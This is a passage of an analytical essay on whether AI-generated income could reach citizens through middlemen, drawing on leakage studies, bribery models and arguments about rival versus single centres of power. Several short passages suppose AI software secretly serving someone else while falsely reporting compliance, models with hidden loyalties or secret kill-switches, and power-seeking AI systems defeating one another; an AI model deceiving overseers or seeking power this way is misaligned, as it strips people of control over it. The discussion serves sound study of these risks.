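Suppose the five owners in the hypothetical country keep paying, whether from sympathy, from fear or because it costs them so little. The money still has to travel from the company through the treasury, the fund, the agency that keeps the list of citizens and the payments firm. The middlemen argument concludes that the promise would fail along this route. It has four premises:

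1. Income from AI can reach citizens only through people who handle it.
2. Anyone who handles it can keep part of it or attach conditions to it.
3. Handlers do so when the recipients cannot punish them.
4. People whose work nobody needs have little to punish anyone with.

Citizens would therefore receive little of the money, or receive it only on the handlers' terms.

Leakage, the money that middlemen keep, makes citizens poorer but leaves them free to live as they like. Control means that whoever handles the payment can stop it or demand something in return. If the agency can delete a person's name from the list, that person has to stay on good terms with the agency, even if nobody there has ever kept any money. Economists have measured leakage in many programmes, but control is harder to measure because no money goes missing when a threat works.

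### The leaky bucket

The economist Arthur Okun, in *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, and asked how much leakage his readers would accept before giving up. Okun was thinking mainly of administrative costs and of people working or saving less. Theft by the carriers makes another hole, and the losses multiply when the money changes hands several times. If the handlers keep shares l₁, l₂ and so on of whatever reaches them, then

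share delivered = (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × (1 − lₙ)

If five handlers each keep 10 per cent of what reaches them, 59 per cent of the money arrives, and with ten handlers 35 per cent does. If each of the five kept only 2 per cent, 90 per cent would arrive. But one handler can take more than all the others combined. If four keep 2 per cent and the fifth keeps half, only 46 per cent arrives, so a reformer should find out who takes the most before deciding whom to remove. The formula treats each cut as fixed, but handlers watch one another, and several who set their cuts separately may take more in total than one would.

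### Grants that schools did not know about

In the early 1990s Uganda's government allocated every state primary school a grant per pupil for books, chalk and other supplies. *Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) compared the amounts sent from the capital between 1991 and 1995 with the records of 250 schools. On average, 13 per cent of the money arrived, and most schools got nothing. The treasury had released almost all the money and the districts had received it, so the loss occurred at a single stage, in the district offices. By the chain formula, about nineteen successive handlers would each have to keep 10 per cent to cause the same loss.

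Some of this was theft, but most seems to have paid for local politics. Officials raised councillors' allowances, and on the day the money came they met politicians and well-connected citizens to decide how to use it. Few parents or teachers knew that the grant existed, but teachers knew their own salaries, so failing to pay them would have caused far more trouble. Even so, salaries could go to teachers who did not exist, because no one was left unpaid to complain. A clean-up of the payroll found that 20 per cent of salaries in 1993 were paid this way.

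Reinikka and Svensson explain the losses as a bargain. An official receives a grant g for a school and decides how much of it, s, to pass on. The school can accept that amount, or spend c on finding out what the government sent and protesting. If the protest succeeds, which has probability π, the school gets the whole grant and the official pays a fine. The official therefore offers just enough to make a protest not worth the trouble. With a fixed cost and a fixed chance of success, that amount is

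s = g − c/π

If the grant is 100 and a protest costs 30 with an even chance of success, the official passes on 40 and keeps 60. If the protest costs 50 or more, he keeps everything. Schools in richer areas could better afford to complain, and they received a larger share of their grants. For the average school, 1 per cent more local income meant receiving an extra 0.3 percentage points of the grant. This supports the third premise, since recipients with more leverage lost less to the same kind of official.

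Similar surveys in three other African countries found the smallest loss where schools understood what they should receive:

| Programme | Schools surveyed | Share lost | What schools knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 1991–95 | 250 | 87% | Most did not know of the grant |
| Tanzania, 1998 | 45 | 57% | That some support existed, but not how much |
| Ghana, 1998 | 126 | 49% | Little about the value of what arrived |
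| Zambia, 2001, amount set by district officials | 182 | about 75% | Officials decided case by case |
| Zambia, 2001, same fixed grant for each school | 182 | small | The rule and the amount |

The Ghanaian figure is less reliable than the others because it depends on people's memories. The comparison within Zambia is the most useful, because the two programmes ran in the same country at the same time. A universal basic income would resemble Zambia's fixed grant. Everyone would know the amount, and anyone who received less could find out by asking a neighbour.

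### What the newspapers changed

After the Ugandan survey, the government began to publish each transfer in the newspapers, and by 2001 about 80 per cent of the money reached the schools. Development economists often credit publicity for the improvement, but Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, points out that much else changed in those years. The government abolished compulsory school fees, enrolment almost doubled, and the grant per pupil doubled as well. The money also moved into separate bank accounts, and foreign donors made their support conditional on most schools receiving at least half of their grants.

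The total grant roughly quadrupled in value, while the amount that officials diverted fell by only 12 per cent after inflation. If they had taken the same amount as before, the share reaching schools would still have risen from 22 per cent in 1995 to about 79 per cent. The bargaining formula gives the same pattern, since the official keeps c/π however large the grant is. Hubbard thinks officials would probably have taken much more from the larger grant without the new safeguards, so publicity may have helped considerably to hold the amount steady.

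Schools with access to newspapers received a somewhat larger share than schools without. In *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, Kuecken and Valfort rechecked that result using the raw data. The journal version, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirms that the campaign reduced capture and, with a better measure of enrolment, that more children went to school. It does not support the original claim that they also learned more.

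An experiment in Indonesia gives cleaner evidence that information helps. In *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) used a trial in over 550 villages to study the effect of mailing eligible households cards with details of a subsidised rice programme. Eligible households received 26 per cent more subsidy in villages with cards. Other households received no less, so the gain came from reduced leakage.

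### Rice in the villages and money abroad

Indonesia's rice programme had been losing rice since its early days. It let poor households buy 20 kilograms a month at about 60 per cent below the market price, and village heads handed out the rice with almost no supervision. Olken (2005), in *Corruption and the Costs of Redistribution*, compared warehouse records with household surveys in 100 villages and found that at least 18 per cent of the rice had disappeared. This minimum is based on the assumption that every household that got any rice got the full 20 kilograms. A separate survey found that only 19 per cent of them did. If they got at most 15 kilograms, the loss was 28 per cent.

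The loss fell unevenly. Olken observed each village twice, and a tenth of these observations accounted for 61 per cent of the missing rice, while more than two-thirds showed no loss. In one village, residents said that deliveries had stopped, while warehouse records still showed 1.6 tons a month. A payment with average leakage of 18 per cent might therefore reach most citizens in full and some hardly ever.

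Olken also tried to answer Okun's question for this programme. Raising a dollar in tax costs the public more than a dollar, because taxes discourage work and trade. In one version of the calculation, the programme did more good than harm only if that cost was below $1.12. Without theft, the limit would have been $1.35. Olken concludes that corruption may have turned a useful programme into a harmful one, but this depends heavily on the cost of raising money. One estimate for Indonesia and Bangladesh was only $1.04 to $1.05, which would make the programme worth running despite the theft. If Trammell and Patel are right that taxing the owners of machines would do less harm than taxing workers, redistribution in an AI economy could lose more money on the way than Indonesia's programme could and still be worth running.

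Local elites can also benefit without stealing, by getting their families onto the list of recipients. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, looked for this in 400 Indonesian villages. In existing programmes, the families of village officials were up to 8 percentage points more likely to receive benefits than equally well-off neighbours, while the families of informal leaders, such as teachers and clergy, were less likely to receive them. Ending the officials' advantage would have raised the welfare gains by only about half of 1 per cent. Better data on who was poor would have raised them by more than 20 times as much.

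The harm was small partly because these elites were, on average, only 9 per cent richer than their neighbours. Helping them instead of a poor family wasted much less than helping a billionaire would. A payment to everyone would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to judge who was poor. The result does not cover rice that never reaches the village, so it offers no reassurance about those losses.

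Ministers and their friends can take aid money before it reaches the people it is meant for. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, matched World Bank payments to the 22 countries most dependent on them with deposits in foreign banks. When a country received aid worth 1 per cent of its annual output, its residents' deposits in havens such as Switzerland rose by 3.4 per cent in the same quarter, while their deposits in other financial centres did not rise. The increase in haven deposits equalled about 7.5 per cent of the aid. The share was about 15 per cent for the seven most dependent countries and about 4 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for a wider group of 46.

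Andersen and colleagues could not see who owned the accounts, so some deposits might have been fees that local contractors moved abroad. This seems less likely, because deposits rose less when local contractors did more of the work. The estimate leaves out any money that officials spent on houses and luxury goods or hid behind shell companies. Earlier research on oil put the loss at 15 per cent in countries with weak political institutions, and donors' monitoring may explain why less aid goes missing. Tax from an AI company would be more like oil money than aid, since no foreign donor would be checking where it went.

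### Removing the handlers in India

India guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and local officials have often claimed wages for work that nobody did. The state of Andhra Pradesh tried to prevent this with biometric cards. Bank employees hired in the villages used the cards to check the identity of each worker or pensioner, then paid them in cash. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, introduced the cards.

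After two years only about half of payments used the new system, but households were earning 24 per cent more from the work scheme, with no change in government spending on it. Leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31 per cent to about 18 per cent. The reduction was worth $38.5 million a year, more than nine times the cost of the system. Workers got their money between 6 and 10 days sooner. Andhra Pradesh still used middlemen to make the payments, but it had replaced the old ones with better ones. This change seems to have made payments faster, while the biometric check seems to have reduced the fraud.

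Bihar, another Indian state, took two levels of officials out of the process of funding wages. Previously, a village council that needed money for wages asked for an advance, which officials at the block and district levels had to approve. This took three months on average. The state had already told districts to refill a council's account whenever it ran low, but they ignored this and went on bargaining. Under the new system, the council entered the names of people who had worked, and the money for their wages came automatically.

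In principle this could have increased theft. Suppose a village official can claim 100 rupees for an invented worker but has to give 60 to his superiors. He may decide that the remaining 40 are not worth the risk of being caught. If his superiors lose their hold over him, he can keep all 100, and the fraud becomes more tempting. In Bihar, the list of names probably kept officials honest, because it let an auditor visit the workers within days instead of months.

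Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2022), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, tested the reform in an experiment covering 33 million people. Spending fell by 24 per cent, yet a separate household survey found no fall in wages or in the number of people with work. The lists contained fewer invented households, and officials' median declared wealth was 14 per cent lower than in areas without the reform. Workers waited longer for their pay, and the money saved went back to the government.

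The officials who lost out from the reform had it stopped after seven months. The household survey was not ready, so the only available figures showed lower spending and later payments, and officials could argue that the reform was ruining the programme. The full results later helped to persuade the national government to adopt a similar system, which cut spending on wages by 19 per cent, a saving that lasted for several years. Middlemen can evidently use a reform's real faults to defend their place in the chain.

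Stricter checks can also turn away people who are entitled to benefits. When the Indian state of Jharkhand began to require biometric identification for subsidised food, corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point, according to *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025). The state had also cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to "ghosts". The news site The Wire reported that close to 88 per cent of the deleted cards in the researchers' sample belonged to genuine households, so counting every deleted card as a fraud prevented would greatly overstate the fraud.

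Even the claim that corruption fell is disputed. Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call the episode "pain without gain" and the published summaries misleading, while the original researchers stand by their interpretation. Both sides accept that genuine recipients lost food, a loss that a study of spending alone would have missed.

### What automatic payment by AI would change

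An AI system could do most of these officials' work. It could keep the list of citizens, calculate what the company owes, send out the money and phone every recipient each month to ask whether it had arrived. In the hypothetical country, this would leave two main places where people could take a cut: the company, which reports its own profits, and the ministers, who decide how much of the tax to pay out. If each of the original five handlers kept 10 per cent, reducing them to two would raise the share delivered from 59 to 81 per cent. The Indian results suggest that savings of this size are possible within a few years, but the studies of aid and oil suggest that the ministers would be harder to deal with than the clerks.

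But control would become more concentrated. Whoever runs the system could stop anyone's payment, or everyone's, without needing a clerk to delete a name or a bank to refuse a withdrawal. The ration-card reforms cut off well over a million people at some point, although their stated target was fraud. A government that wanted to punish a striking city could deliberately cut off as many people in an afternoon and call it a technical fault.

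The chain formula also shows how likely the removed officials were to block an abusive order. Suppose a minister orders them to cut off opposition supporters, every official in the chain has to cooperate, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The order gets through five officials 59 per cent of the time and through fifty about 0.5 per cent of the time. With no officials, it always gets through. A long chain loses money and is hard to abuse for the same reason, which is that many people have to do what the person at the top wants.

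Real officials offer less protection than this calculation suggests, because they do not decide independently. Once a few have obeyed, the rest will probably follow. A minister can also fill the agency with loyal staff. When officials in Bihar resisted orders from above, they were protecting their own power and income. But some disobedience is kinder, as when village heads in Olken's study shared rice more widely than the rules intended. There was enough rice to give 33 per cent of households a full ration, and partly because of this sharing, 56 per cent reported receiving some.

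A country could keep some of this protection without the theft by making payments harder to stop than to make. The system could pay everyone automatically but require a court and several officials to agree before it cut anyone off. It would also need a way to pay people it fails to recognise. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, drawing on more than a decade of research on biometric payments in India, recommend offering offline alternatives and putting recipients' experience before savings. Such rules protect people only to the extent that the public can check that the software follows them, since software secretly designed to serve someone else could ignore the court and falsely report compliance.

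### If output grew a hundredfold

Rapid growth could make sharing cheap for the owners, and it could also leave people comfortable even after middlemen had taken nearly everything. If output grows a hundredfold and the powerful capture 99 per cent of it, the remaining 1 per cent equals all of today's output. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* makes this argument about wealth, and adds that after millionfold growth redistributing 0.0001 per cent would be enough. The United States redistributes about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. The blog's earlier post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* jokingly describes the worst case under an oligarchy as owning "a terraformed moon", based on a pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

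This is a good answer to leakage. Even if handlers passed on only 13 per cent, as Uganda's district officials did, the owners would have to release just 7.7 per cent of output for 1 per cent to arrive, which is less than a third of what the US government redistributes now. It is also encouraging that the Ugandan officials took about the same amount from a grant four times as large. If handlers can take only a fixed sum before people protest, their share shrinks with growth.

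But that limit existed because schools could protest with some chance of success. In the bargaining formula, the official's take, c/π, grows without limit as the chance of success falls towards zero. He can then keep the whole payment, whether it is 100 euros or 10,000. Growth alone doesn't ensure that he passes on even 1 per cent. He would do so only out of generosity or caution, and a handler far down the chain may have less of either than the donor who pledged the money.

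Growth also takes time. At 30 per cent a year, output would take about 17 and a half years to grow a hundredfold, and at 3 per cent about 156 years. After five years at 30 per cent, output would be 3.7 times today's, so 1 per cent of it would equal less than 4 per cent of today's output. Astral Codex Ten accepts that people in the industries AI affects first may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough. Leakage would do most harm in those early years, when many people were losing their wages and total output was still small.

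Abundance does much less to limit officials' control over recipients. A worker who gets a tenth of his income from the state can refuse an official's demand and live on the rest, but someone who gets all of it from the state would lose his whole income, however large the payment was. A generous payment would help if people could save enough to live on for years and keep those savings where the people running the payment could not freeze them. But a government that pays everyone through one system may well run their accounts through it too.

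The owners of the other 99 per cent would have 99 times today's entire output to spend each year, and they could put some of it into police drones, surveillance and persuasion. Citizens would be no poorer than people are now, but they would be far weaker relative to those owners. Epoch AI notes that a basic income gives citizens very limited control of the capital behind it, mainly through their right to vote. If their votes stopped mattering, the payments could depend on obedience even if they arrived in full every month.

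## Testing whether rival actors restrain one another

Citizens without leverage could do little if a minister or owner withheld their payment or attached conditions to it. By contrast, Alexander argues in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that no coalition of the powerful would be large enough to overthrow the government, so voters could still tax the rich. He thinks voters may become more eager to do so once growth no longer depends on capitalists, and that a tax that kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would slowly shrink every fortune relative to the economy. He finds this "pretty likely".

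James Madison made a similar case for the American constitution in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). He argued that a majority would seldom unite to wrong a minority in a society with many separate interests. He considered voters the primary control on a government, but also wanted "auxiliary precautions", such as dividing power between a president and two houses of a legislature.

A coalition among the five owners in the hypothetical country is hard to hold together. If all five are equally strong, any three can overrule the other two and each take a third of the spoils. The two losers can then offer one of the three 40 per cent to change sides and still keep 30 per cent each. Anyone who joins a coup therefore has to fear that his partners will replace him. But the ten million citizens get no offer unless they can add something to a coalition, such as votes that count.

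Deadlock also protects only what already exists. Rivals who cannot agree on anything leave a payment in place if the law sends it out automatically, but their deadlock stops it if parliament has to renew it every year. Madison saw such obstruction as an advantage of a large and varied republic, and in Federalist No. 10 he listed an equal division of property among the "wicked" projects it would obstruct.

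### Rivals a citizen can choose between

Having several powerful actors can make things worse for the people who depend on them. Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Corruption* that weak governments suffer very high corruption because they do not control their agencies, so each agency sets its bribes separately.

Suppose businesses have to bribe officials for permits, which cost the officials nothing to issue. The businesses' projects vary evenly in value from 0 to €1 million, and a business goes ahead if its project is worth at least the total bribe. With P for the total bribe in millions, the share of projects that go ahead is

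Q = 1 − P

A single official who charges a bribe of P earns P × (1 − P), which is highest when P is 1/2, so half the projects go ahead. Now suppose each business needs permits from two officials. If the second charges p₂, the first earns p₁ × (1 − p₁ − p₂) and does best by charging (1 − p₂)/2. The second reasons the same way, so both charge 1/3. The total bribe is 2/3, and only a third of the projects go ahead. Together, the two officials also earn less than a single official would, because each ignores the bribes the other loses when his own bribe stops a project.

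If two officials can each issue the same permit, and a business needs only one, they undercut each other until the bribe reaches zero. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken 2017) adds that the bribe falls but does not disappear if the officials compete on the number of permits they issue rather than on price.

| Who issues the permits | Total bribe | Projects that go ahead | Officials' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
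| One official | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two officials, both needed | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Five officials, all needed | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/36 |
| Two officials, either will do, competing on price | 0 | all | 0 |
| Two officials, either will do, competing on quantity | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 |

*The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2007) tests this using bribes paid by lorry drivers in Indonesia. Surveyors rode on 304 trips and saw drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff, about 20 per trip. A driver has to pass every checkpoint on his route, so the checkpoints resemble officials whose permits are all needed. When the number of checkpoints changed for reasons unrelated to the bribes, the bribes changed as the model predicts. The officials also charged different drivers different prices, as an ordinary monopolist would.

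The monthly payment has the same problem if a citizen needs the registry to confirm her name, the agency to approve her claim and a single payments firm to send the money. Each can demand a fee or a favour from her, regardless of what the others demand. If any of three firms could deliver the whole payment, one that charged too much would lose customers. Similarly, an agency that can run its software on either of two companies' AI models can bargain with both. But if it cannot do without a particular model developer and a particular chip supplier, each can raise its prices.

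Different companies own the stages of AI's supply chain. This seems like a healthy spread of power, but buyers may pay more in total than they would if one company owned every stage. A merger could therefore lower prices, but it would also let one company shut down the whole supply chain.

Citizens need several competing ways to receive the monthly payment, but cutting somebody off should still require several officials' consent. Competition can also help the AI company underpay tax. If either of two tax inspectors could approve its accounts, they might compete for its bribes by accepting ever lower reported profits.

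### Oil money under different governments

In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues tested whether political rivals keep rulers from taking public money. They used bank records from 1977 to 2010 to measure how much residents of about 170 countries had deposited in 17 havens, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands. No single ruler sets the world oil price, so a sudden rise gives the rulers of oil-rich countries money they did not plan for.

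When the oil price doubled, haven deposits from oil-rich autocracies rose by 22 per cent more than those from oil-poor autocracies. The increase equalled almost 1.5 per cent of annual output, or about 15 per cent of the windfall. Other oil-rich countries showed no such effect. Further tests compared countries by specific institutions. The figures below are estimates of the extra rise in haven deposits from oil-rich countries when the price doubled.

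| Institution | Most autocratic form | Middle form | Most democratic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal parties | All banned: 39% | One: 13% | Several: 5% |
| Parties that exist in practice | None: 52% | One: 17% | Several: 4% |
| Choice of head of government | No election: 22% | Indirect election: 17% | Direct election: −1% |
| Legislature | None, or one without parties: 23% | Ruling party only: 8% | Several parties: 7% |

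Only the estimates for the most autocratic forms were statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimate for legislatures barely was. On a finer scale of democracy, the effect appeared only in the worst autocracies, and better institutions above that threshold made no further difference. Standard ratings of perceived corruption did not predict the effect, so a country's reputation for low corruption is weak evidence that its rulers do not take the money.

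Even a ruling party without legal opponents may restrain a dictator, perhaps because its members want their share. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the public is protected than it seems. A ruler who needs a party may have to spend oil money on jobs and contracts for its members, while one who answers to nobody can send it to Switzerland, and only the second use shows up in foreign bank accounts. The study also leaves out shares and bonds, and cannot trace deposits that rulers hold through shell companies.

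In autocracies, deposits in tax havens began to rise a few quarters before an election, especially in oil-producing countries. Olson's theory of bandits predicts this for rulers who may soon lose power.

### Why voters remove checks

Voters have sometimes chosen to give up the restraints that Madison recommended. In Venezuela, 72 per cent of voters approved a constitution in 1999 that abolished one house of the legislature and gave the president more power. Ecuador followed with 64 per cent in 2008 and Bolivia with 61 per cent in 2009. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) offers a reason why sensible voters might do this.

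In their model, a poor majority elects a president who cares about the poor but also wants money. Without checks, he taxes the rich as much as he can, keeps some of the revenue and gives the rest to the poor. With checks, the legislature prevents him from keeping any. That makes him cheap to buy, because even a modest bribe is worth a lot to a politician who gets nothing extra from his office. Let T be the tax revenue, R the amount an unchecked president would keep, and q the probability that the rich manage to organise a bribe. If the president cares enough about money, a bribe persuades him to give the poor nothing, so on average they receive (1 − q) × T with checks and T − R without. They prefer to remove the checks if

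q > R/T

Suppose the tax raises €100 billion and an unchecked president would keep €15 billion. If the rich have a 20 per cent chance of successfully bribing a president constrained by checks, the poor can expect €80 billion with checks and €85 billion without. The rich can get the €100 billion back for a bribe of less than €15 billion.

The result changes if honest judges would stop half of all bribery, because the chance of a successful bribe then falls to 10 per cent and the poor do better with checks. The rich can also hurt themselves by organising too well. Their income rises with their chance of buying the president until voters lose patience and remove the checks, and the president then taxes them fully. The five owners would therefore have a selfish reason to accept limits on lobbying, though each might prefer that only the other four hold back.

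AI would probably make voters more willing to remove checks on the president. The model predicts that they are more willing when there is more revenue to collect and, in one version, when inequality is higher. But it covers a single term of office and assumes that the president's sympathy for the poor never changes. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a president uses his new powers to end elections, after which he could keep €15 billion in the first year and everything in the tenth.

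The evidence fits the theory but does not confirm it. In a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries, poorer people and supporters of redistribution were more likely to favour closing the legislature where the elite seemed to have captured politics than where democracy was stronger. Campaigners for the new constitutions complained about control by an "oligarchy", but Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the presidents never said in their speeches that checks make politicians cheaper to buy.

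### One generous owner among many

Outsiders might also benefit because one of the powerful happens to be generous. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explores this with a model of how people would divide the resources of space. Most power-holders in the model are easygoing. They want a good life nearby and care little about distant galaxies. A few, whom the paper calls bodhisattvas, want to use as much of space's resources as possible to create flourishing lives. A few others want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. If there are B bodhisattvas and R competitors, the bodhisattvas get B/(B + R) of the resources the easygoing majority does not want.

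Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a competitor. With N power-holders, the share of the possible good that the bodhisattvas can expect to achieve is

1/2 × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)^N]

A group of five will almost certainly contain neither type, while a group of 100,000 will contain several of each. Forethought also considers destroyers, people who would ruin everything for everyone if they could. The last column is based on the assumption that one person in 100,000 is a destroyer and that one destroyer is enough to ruin everything.

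| Power-holders | Expected share of the possible good | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |

Forethought estimates that the best number of actors is between 10,000 and a million, but this depends heavily on guesses about how common each type of actor is. It thinks the true number is probably higher, because the model leaves out fairness and the fact that power grabs tend to select bad people. It also thinks a single destroyer with that much power is rather unlikely.

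The model gives reason to hope that outsiders would benefit only if the generous person can trade with the others and does not want the same resources they do. Both conditions might hold for a basic income in a very rich economy, since one owner out of thousands could pay for it. They would fail if the other owners wanted citizens to be dependent, because no bargain could satisfy both sides. The model also treats power-holders as if they differed from one another as much as people picked at random, but five founders of one company, or the officers behind a coup, would be much more alike.

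Redistribution could also happen if every owner were only slightly generous. Suppose each owner values a euro spent on the poor at m euros spent on himself, where m is less than 1. He would not give a euro alone, but he would agree to give one if all N owners did the same and N × m was more than 1. Five owners would each have to value a euro for the poor at more than 20 cents, while for a thousand owners anything over a tenth of a cent would be enough. Small groups can reach agreements more easily, but a large group needs much less generosity from each member. The large group would also need a way to make everyone pay, such as a tax.

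Owners may find other things to fund together, though. Suppose each of a hundred owners values a euro spent on the poor at 2 cents and a euro spent on guarding their property at 5 cents. If each contributes one euro, the resulting €100 is worth €2 to every owner when spent on the poor and €5 when spent on guards, so they would pay for the guards first.

### How rivals stop restraining one another

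Rivals who could restrain one another may find it more profitable not to. The failures differ in what an outsider could notice:

| Failure | What happens | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Competitors agree to stop competing | Payments firms raise fees together although their costs have not risen |
| Side payments | Someone seeking control pays others not to object | A company drops a lawsuit shortly after winning a government contract |
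| Speed | A change takes effect before anyone can block it | Officials can replace a payment system faster than a court can suspend the order |
| Poor information | Rivals do not see what is happening, or all see the same false picture | Ministries, courts and newspapers rely on one supplier's AI for their analysis |

A price agreement lasts if each member earns more by keeping it than by cheating. Suppose a cheat takes the whole group's profit until it is caught and earns nothing afterwards, and firms value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. If catching a cheat takes a year, an agreement can hold among up to ten equal firms. If AI cuts that to a month, the agreement can hold among more than a hundred. Having many payments firms therefore offers less protection against collusion if they can all watch one another's prices.

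Side payments are more dangerous, because they can give every rival a reason to accept a takeover that harms the public. Suppose an owner would gain €100 billion by taking control of the state, four other owners would lose €15 billion each, and citizens would lose €200 billion. He can pay each of the four €20 billion and still keep €20 billion. All five owners are better off, but the country as a whole loses €160 billion. Citizens could stop this only if the takeover also required their consent.

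Today such a bargain is risky for the four, since the new ruler might not honor it. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI systems might one day enforce deals permanently, though nobody knows if this is technically possible. Such enforcement would make promises to citizens more reliable, but it would do the same for conspiracies against them. Several powers could, for example, permanently divide up the world's resources, and no public outside the agreement could reopen it.

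Rivals also need separate sources of information. If four rivals each have an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a power grab in time, the chance that at least one does is 94 per cent. If all four depend on the same AI-written briefing, they will all spot it or all miss it, and the chance stays at 50 per cent. Hadshar worries more about journalists and judges being misled than about the general public, and expects events to move so fast that these professionals will have to use AI to decide what deserves their attention.

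### When rivals protect outsiders

Alexander's argument is much stronger for coups than for the monthly payment. Powerful people have their own reasons to prevent a coup, but they lose nothing when a minister skims the citizens' money, and may get a share. The oil study is consistent with this. Modest political competition seems to stop rulers from hiding money abroad, but may only spread the money among more insiders.

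Rivals protect outsiders if they gain from it. An opposition party that can win the next election has a reason to expose a shortfall in the payment if voters know how much they should have received. A bank that earns its fee only when the money arrives has a reason to complain about a slow agency. Both incentives depend on citizens being free to switch parties or banks, and parties have a reason to compete for votes only while the winner of an election really governs.

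The rules for unpaid money also affect whether the owners restrain one another. If payments that never reach citizens go back to the company, all five owners gain from every deleted name, however much they dislike one another. They gain much less from delay if the money is still owed to the citizen, with interest.

At least one rival must also be beyond the reach of both the owners' money and the prime minister's orders. Independent courts could do this, as they do in the model of bribery, but judges would need their own budget and AI that neither side supplies. Without such a rival, measures that restrain one side may free the other. Hadshar gives the example of inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties. Inspection could stop a company from staging a coup, but it could also remove a safeguard that the company had secretly built in to disable its models if a government used them to seize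 power.

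## Weighing rivalry against a single centre of power

Rival powers protect payments to citizens only when they gain from doing so. A single power strong enough to overrule every owner and minister might protect those payments better, or it might keep the money with nobody left to object. The choice between rivalry and a single power also affects larger dangers, above all war and the spread of weapons that could kill millions.

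### What one centre could do

A single developer would have no competitor to race. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September to work on safety, a pause the company says hurt its competitive position. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a joint statement in which leaders of several labs said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

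The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to AI labs. Suppose each of two labs values a shared slowdown at 3, winning alone at 4, a race between both at 1 and falling behind at 0. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and end up with 1, though both could have had 3. A single owner of both labs would slow them down. Racing is risky even if AI obeys its operators, because a hurried lab may skip the search for hidden loyalties.

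A single centre of power for the whole world would also leave no great powers to fight each other, and it could keep dangerous weapons in few hands. It could collect the worldwide tax on capital that Trammell and Patel think necessary, because owners could not move to another jurisdiction. Ten per cent of this year's world output would pay everyone about $1,500, including people in countries with no AI company to tax. No institution today could collect or distribute that money. An authority that could do so might still choose not to, and nobody could vote it out or threaten it from abroad.

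### What several centres preserve

Duettmann argues in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that people discuss the dangers of many powers far more than the dangers of one. (Duettmann works for the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI.) If a single organisation holds all the power, everyone suffers when it makes a serious mistake or a thief breaks into it. It will probably also test its AI less thoroughly than a field of competitors would. Large institutions tend to drift from their purpose and stifle new ideas, and under a single authority nobody could point to a better-run alternative.

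Supreme power also attracts ruthless people, and dividing it gives them less reason to kill or cheat for any one position. A contender with a 10 per cent chance of winning something worth €10 trillion could rationally spend up to €1 trillion trying. If the top job were worth €100 billion, the limit with the same odds would be €10 billion.

When there are several countries, people can also leave a bad government. Bostrom counted emigration among the pressures on such governments, but AI could weaken it. Countries often admit foreigners for their labour, which AI could make less necessary, and a country that pays every resident a monthly income has a reason to keep newcomers out. Citizens of the hypothetical country of ten million might be allowed to leave but find no country willing to admit them.

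Duettmann adds that even trying to create a single centre of power could be dangerous. If a rival nuclear power believed that one project was about to gain permanent control of the world, it might attack while it still could. A single centre is supposed to end great-power war, but the risk of such a war would be highest just before it took control. Duettmann also points out that unchecked rule has often led to totalitarianism and mass murder. Those cases were all states with neighbours, so it's unclear whether a world government would behave better or worse. Duettmann accepts that a world of several powers has its own dangers, including unstable standoffs and the spread of weapons, and claims only that it deserves more study.

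### A model of who strikes first

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AI systems that act on their own and seek power. They imagine that one in ten of these systems is aligned, meaning that it shares human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of being ruled by an aligned system. If many survive, some will almost certainly be aligned, and together those will hold about a tenth of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome unless the systems are likely to fight long wars that kill human bystanders.

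The expected amount of friendly power is the same in both cases, so the argument for rivalry depends on how much a friendly actor can do with a tenth of the power. That might be enough to keep people alive or pay them a modest income. But if a plan promised citizens a share of output in proportion to their friends' power, rivalry would not increase what they received on average.

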